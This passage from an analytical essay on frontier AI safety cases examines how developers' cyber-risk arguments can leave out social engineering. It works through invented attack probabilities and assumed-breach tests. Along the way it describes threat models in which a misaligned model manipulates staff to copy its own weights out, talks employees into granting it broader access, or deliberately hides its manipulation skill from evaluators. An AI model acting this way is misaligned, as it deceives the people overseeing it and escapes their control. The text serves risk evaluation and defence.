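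A developer that leaves deception off the graph fails the first condition. If it includes deception but runs only hacking tasks, it fails the second, unless it can show that models bad at hacking are also bad at deceiving people. The third condition will be hard for any test of deception to meet, because realistic tasks are especially difficult to create when they involve people, as Balesni and colleagues point out.

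Their examples of harmful abilities include "targeted high-stakes persuasion", which means getting people such as political leaders, executives or those with access to critical infrastructure to take extreme actions. Resetting a password is an ordinary action for an employee, so a model could fail every test of high-stakes persuasion and still be good at getting passwords reset.

The arrows on such a graph don't show whether an attacker needs all the contributing abilities or only one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses three rules to specify this in its models of nine kinds of attack. Under AND, the attacker has to succeed with every technique. Under OR, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. Under CHOICE, the attacker has to pick one technique and succeed with it.

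The rule determines which way an omission distorts the result. Omitting an ability that the attacker must have (AND) makes the model look more dangerous than it is, because the calculation is missing an obstacle, while omitting an alternative way to succeed (OR) makes it look safer. Deceiving an employee is usually an alternative way in, so a developer who leaves it out usually makes the model look safer than it is.

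Filling in the graph is difficult even for people who include deception. Murray and colleagues modelled several attacks that involve it, including business email fraud by amateurs, but had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. They based all their estimates of what AI adds on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. In effect, they had to predict how much a model would help a fraudster from how well it exploits software. They acknowledge this limitation and advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

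### A calculation with two ways in

Suppose a model trying to steal a company's data has a 2% chance of getting in by exploiting software and a 30% chance by deceiving an employee. Once inside, it completes the theft 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the model can try both methods and their chances of success are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.98 × 0.70), or 31.4%.

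| What the developer counts | Chance of getting in | Chance of completing the theft | Chance of at least one theft from 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws only | 2% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Software flaws and deception | 31.4% | 3.1% | 96% |
| Entry granted from the start | 100% | 10% | Over 99% |

A developer that tested only the technical route would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 16. Testing that way in more carefully would barely help, because if the true chance of getting in by exploit were 4% instead of 2%, the combined risk would rise only from 3.1% to 3.3%. It would rise to 6.1% if the true chance of deceiving an employee were 60% instead of 30%.

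Assuming that the two ways in are independent makes little difference here. The model would get in 30% of the time if software exploits worked only at companies where deception would have worked too, and 32% of the time if the two never worked at the same company. Its chance of completing the theft would be 3.0% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

The calculation also makes a more important assumption, that the chance of success after entry is the same however the model got in and whichever company let it in. Suppose half of all companies are careless: deception works on 50% of them, and a model that gets in completes the theft 18% of the time. At the careful half, the figures are 10% and 2%. The averages are still 30% and 10%, but the chance of a theft that starts with deception is now 4.6% instead of 3%, because the companies that let the model in are mostly the ones with weak defences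 inside. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded.

The last column treats the 100 attempts as independent, but in practice a new defence or a warning after the first attacks could affect all the later ones. The column is there because a developer has to specify whether a claim covers one attack or everything people might do with the model in a year.

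Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk limits in their template because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate such limits reliably. Real estimates for each step would be very uncertain, but a developer that wrote them down would have to give a number for deception or explain why there wasn't one.

### Looking for gaps in a finished argument

People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which uses the template by Goemans and colleagues as its example, recommends that other people, including some from outside the company, look for flaws in the case, and it provides a checklist of possible challenges. None of the items is specifically about social engineering, but several would help a reviewer notice that a case had left it out.

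One item is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "cyber risk" may include phishing in the top-level claim but mean only software vulnerabilities in the tests. Another is whether the developer has considered different kinds of attackers, including insiders and people with few resources. A third is whether the developer has considered threats beyond those that come to mind most easily, for example by adding at least one that nobody discusses in the literature.

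The checklist also covers whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. Checking this could reveal that neither the cyber team nor the manipulation team has assessed a call to the help desk, because each left it to the other.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of its argument. They used a small piece of the cyber template, about how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline. The piece has seven components, all of which must hold, so the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

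The same arithmetic shows how one weak component limits overall confidence. If a developer were 99.3% sure of six components but only 80% sure of a seventh, such as the claim that its model can't talk employees out of their logins, its overall confidence would be about 77%, and better hacking tests couldn't raise it above 80%. These figures assume that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer might do better with several different arguments for the same claim, so that one can fail without the whole case failing.

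### Five treatments of deception

A developer that has noticed the gap can deal with it in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they prove.

| Treatment | What it costs | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the claim to technical attacks | Nothing beyond the existing tests | The model is unlikely to cause the harm through software flaws alone |
| Test deception directly | Trials with people, repeated for new models | A limit on how often the model deceives people like those in the trial |
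| Grant entry (an assumed-breach test) | A stricter standard for the technical test | A ceiling on the whole attack, if the model can't deceive anyone later |
| Argue that the model adds nothing | A controlled comparison with attackers who use other tools | The model doesn't make human attackers better at deception |
| Rely on the targets' defences | Evidence about every organisation an attacker might choose | Low risk to well-protected organisations while the protection lasts |

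### Narrowing the claim

The easiest option is to say exactly what the tests cover. In the example above, a developer could truthfully claim that its model has a 0.2% chance of completing the theft through software flaws alone. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether the model could break into a well-maintained server, and it is better than a broad claim that the evidence doesn't support.

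A narrow claim can't justify releasing the model unless another part of the safety case covers what the claim leaves out. Dassanayake and colleagues show how this might work for the risk that a misaligned model copies its own weights out of the company. They split the claim that it won't do so into one branch for cyberattacks and another for manipulation of staff. This fills the most obvious gap, but the two branches could still miss an attack that needs both skills. A model might be unable to reach the weights by hacking alone, and unable to persuade anyone to hand them over, yet able to talk an engineer into granting a permission that makes the hacking easy.

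### Testing deception directly

Dassanayake and colleagues think realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. The testers should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or train it further for the task. They also need to watch for the model failing on purpose because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, a model that hides its skill at manipulation from the testers is already manipulating them.

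As an example of a passing result, they suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the usual calculation, the model would have to be tested on about 4,600 people per task and deceive none of them. Few developers will want to run such a trial, and a fluent model would probably fail it.

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe an indirect approach, in which the developer shows that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. They suggest testing for awareness of its own situation, strategic planning and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. These are easier to test because no one has to be deceived. But the argument is weaker, because it assumes that every successful manipulation needs the missing ability. They note that a model that understands people well but plans badly might still manage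 a short interaction, which would include a call to a help desk.

A smaller trial is more useful for estimating how often the model succeeds than for proving that it can't. If 30 of 100 employees give the model a login, the developer can use roughly 30% as the chance of entry and concentrate on what happens next. If the model completed only 0.5% of thefts after entry, instead of 10%, the chance of the whole theft would be about 0.15%. The developer could then concede that its model can deceive people and still claim that it can't steal the data.

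### Granting the way in

An assumed-breach test gives the model a foothold from the start, so the developer doesn't need a human trial. If the model still fails, it doesn't matter how well it could have deceived someone to get in. However, this makes the estimate more pessimistic. In the invented example, the developer has to use 10% instead of 3.1%, which may put the model over a threshold it would otherwise have stayed below.

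The result is an upper bound on the model's capability only if the foothold is at least as good as anything the model could obtain by deception. If the model might talk an administrator out of a password, a test that starts from a junior employee's account is too weak to support the developer's claim. The result also depends on how well the company is defended. At Odido, a model that started with the employee's login might have needed very little skill, so failure in a well-defended cyber range would not be evidence that a model would fail at a company like that.

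The treatment therefore works best when the harm is severe enough to require much difficult work after entry. A developer could assume that deception obtains every office login at an electricity company and still argue that its model can't cause a blackout. If the control system is on an isolated network, the developer can also ask whether the model could get anyone to carry something inside. Only developers of weaker models can still rely on this argument, since the strongest models complete some of these cyber ranges.

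### Deception after entry

The ceiling also depends on the model having nobody to deceive once it is inside. Suppose the 10% in the example comes from two steps, where the model gets administrator's rights by technical means 20% of the time and from there completes the theft 50% of the time. A cyber range without people would measure this combined 10% rate.

Suppose the company has an administrator who grants the model's request for those rights 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the first employee, because the request comes from a colleague's real account. If the two ways of getting the rights are independent, the model obtains them with a probability of 1 − (0.80 × 0.40), or 68%. It then completes 34% of thefts after entry, instead of 10%. Multiplying by the 31.4% chance of getting in gives a 10.7% chance that the whole attack succeeds. This is higher than the 10% from the assumed-breach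 test, which was supposed to be an upper limit on the true risk.

Murray and colleagues allow for something similar in their models. They note that attackers may use the same tactic several times in an attack and that a method that has worked once may work more easily the next time. They therefore ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic in the attack. Deception could be treated the same way, but a single estimate for "deceives employees" would have to cover both a phone call from a stranger and a message from a trusted colleague's account.

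A developer could also run the range twice with a simulated administrator, one who refuses every request and one who agrees to every request. If the model fails both times, the developer doesn't need to know how persuasive the model is. If it fails only when the administrator refuses, the developer has found a step that depends on deception and can measure how often real administrators would agree.

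### The argument that the model adds nothing

Many criminals can already deceive help desks, so a developer may argue that its model gives them no extra ability to do so. Goemans and colleagues frame their whole template as a claim that the model doesn't raise an attacker to a higher level. The developer could test this with a controlled trial of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes.

Even if a developer showed convincingly that its model adds nothing to deception, it still couldn't ignore deception. Suppose a criminal working without the model can get into 30% of companies by phone but can complete only 1% of thefts after that, for an overall success rate of 0.3%. A model that doesn't help with the phone call but raises the success rate after entry to 10% would raise the overall rate to 3%, making the criminal ten times as likely to succeed. The developer therefore also needs an assumed-breach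 test.

Comparing a new model with existing AI models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Jackson and colleagues criticise frameworks that do this, rather than comparing the model with what people could do without AI, because the increase can then pass as acceptable progress. For example, if each of ten successive models makes phishing 10% more successful than the one before, every developer can say that its model changed little, even though the ten models together would have multiplied the success rate by about 2.6.

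The comparison doesn't work for a misaligned model that attacks on its own initiative, because there would have been no attack without the model. That is true even if human criminals could also have fooled the company's help desk. When a criminal uses a model, it makes sense to ask how much the model added, because the criminal might have attacked anyway.

A misaligned model might not have to get in, either, if the company already uses it. Dassanayake and colleagues worry that such a model could argue that it needs broader access, and that an employee might agree in good faith. To address this risk, the developer has to show what the model could achieve from the position the company has given it. Goemans and colleagues don't cover this case because they leave AI systems that act on their own to later research.

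### Relying on the targets' defences

A developer could instead argue that organisations will stop the model's attempts. Goemans and colleagues leave some room for this argument, since each of their risk models specifies a target, and their definition of hardened infrastructure includes staff trained to resist threats. But the claim would then be partly about the targets as well as the model, and it would have to hold for whichever organisations an attacker chose.

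Awareness training is weak support for such a claim. It hardly reduced failures at the American healthcare organisation, and about one in ten recipients at Braunschweig clicked on the personalised AI emails despite training. A developer therefore can't assume that trained employees won't be deceived. Training may still be useful, since it may lead more people to report attacks.

Phishing-resistant login is more promising because it doesn't depend on the employee noticing anything. The employee signs in with a passkey or a physical security key, which produces a response valid only for the real website's address, so a copy of the site at another address gets nothing usable. If properly enforced, this kind of login should have stopped the fake pages used at Odido and in the Microsoft 365 campaign.

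The protection wouldn't have stopped the conversation, though. An impostor who can't steal a login may ask the help desk to register a new device, persuade the employee to install a remote-control program, or ask for the information directly. Some organisations also keep a weaker login method for people who lose their key, which an attacker can ask to use. So the protection is strong evidence that one technique would fail, but much weaker evidence that deception in general would.

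When protection is uneven, the average chance of theft can also understate the risk. Suppose phishing-resistant login reduces the chance of getting in by deception from 30% to 3%, and nothing else in the example changes. The chance of a theft from a protected company falls from 3.1% to about 0.5%. If half of all companies adopt it, the average across companies is 1.8%. But an attacker who can tell which companies are unprotected will attack those, and their chance of a theft is still 3.1%. Organisations are often slow to adopt even urgent protections, as Verizon's figures on unrepaired software flaws show.

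Defences also change after the developer makes its claim. A company may replace its help desk with a cheaper contractor or stop enforcing a rule that annoys its staff. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if defences get worse, so it would have to predict such changes years ahead.

### Can a developer grant every human step?

A test that granted the model every form of human help wouldn't need to measure deception, but no developer could then sustain a claim of inability, even for a harmless model. In the example, the chance of theft is 10% if the test grants entry and 50% if it also grants the administrator's help. If the attack is a fraudulent payment and the test also grants the clerk's approval, the model succeeds by sending an email, so the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from an old chatbot.

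Balesni and colleagues face a similar problem in a hypothetical case about safeguards. One team tries to defeat the measures that control a model, and another defends them. Giving the attackers full control over the model's internal workings would be the cautious choice, but they expect that even safe and effective measures would then fail, making the test "unwinnable" for the defenders. Balesni and colleagues instead restrict the attackers and test separately whether the measure in question is reliable.

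A developer can also assume that an attacker's deception will succeed. This makes sense when many employees could provide the help and the attacker can keep trying until one of them does, as when the attacker wants an ordinary login at a large company. It makes less sense when the attack needs one of three people who can approve a large payment, because the attacker has few chances and the step may be the hardest in the attack. In that case, the developer would do better to measure how often people in similar jobs comply with deceptive requests.

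The objection is weaker when the attack contains no difficult technical step. If a model fails to cause the harm only because the test assumes that a clerk will refuse, the claim of inability depends on the model being unable to deceive the clerk, however many hacking tests the developer has run. The developer can test whether the model can deceive people, or drop the claim of inability and argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm.
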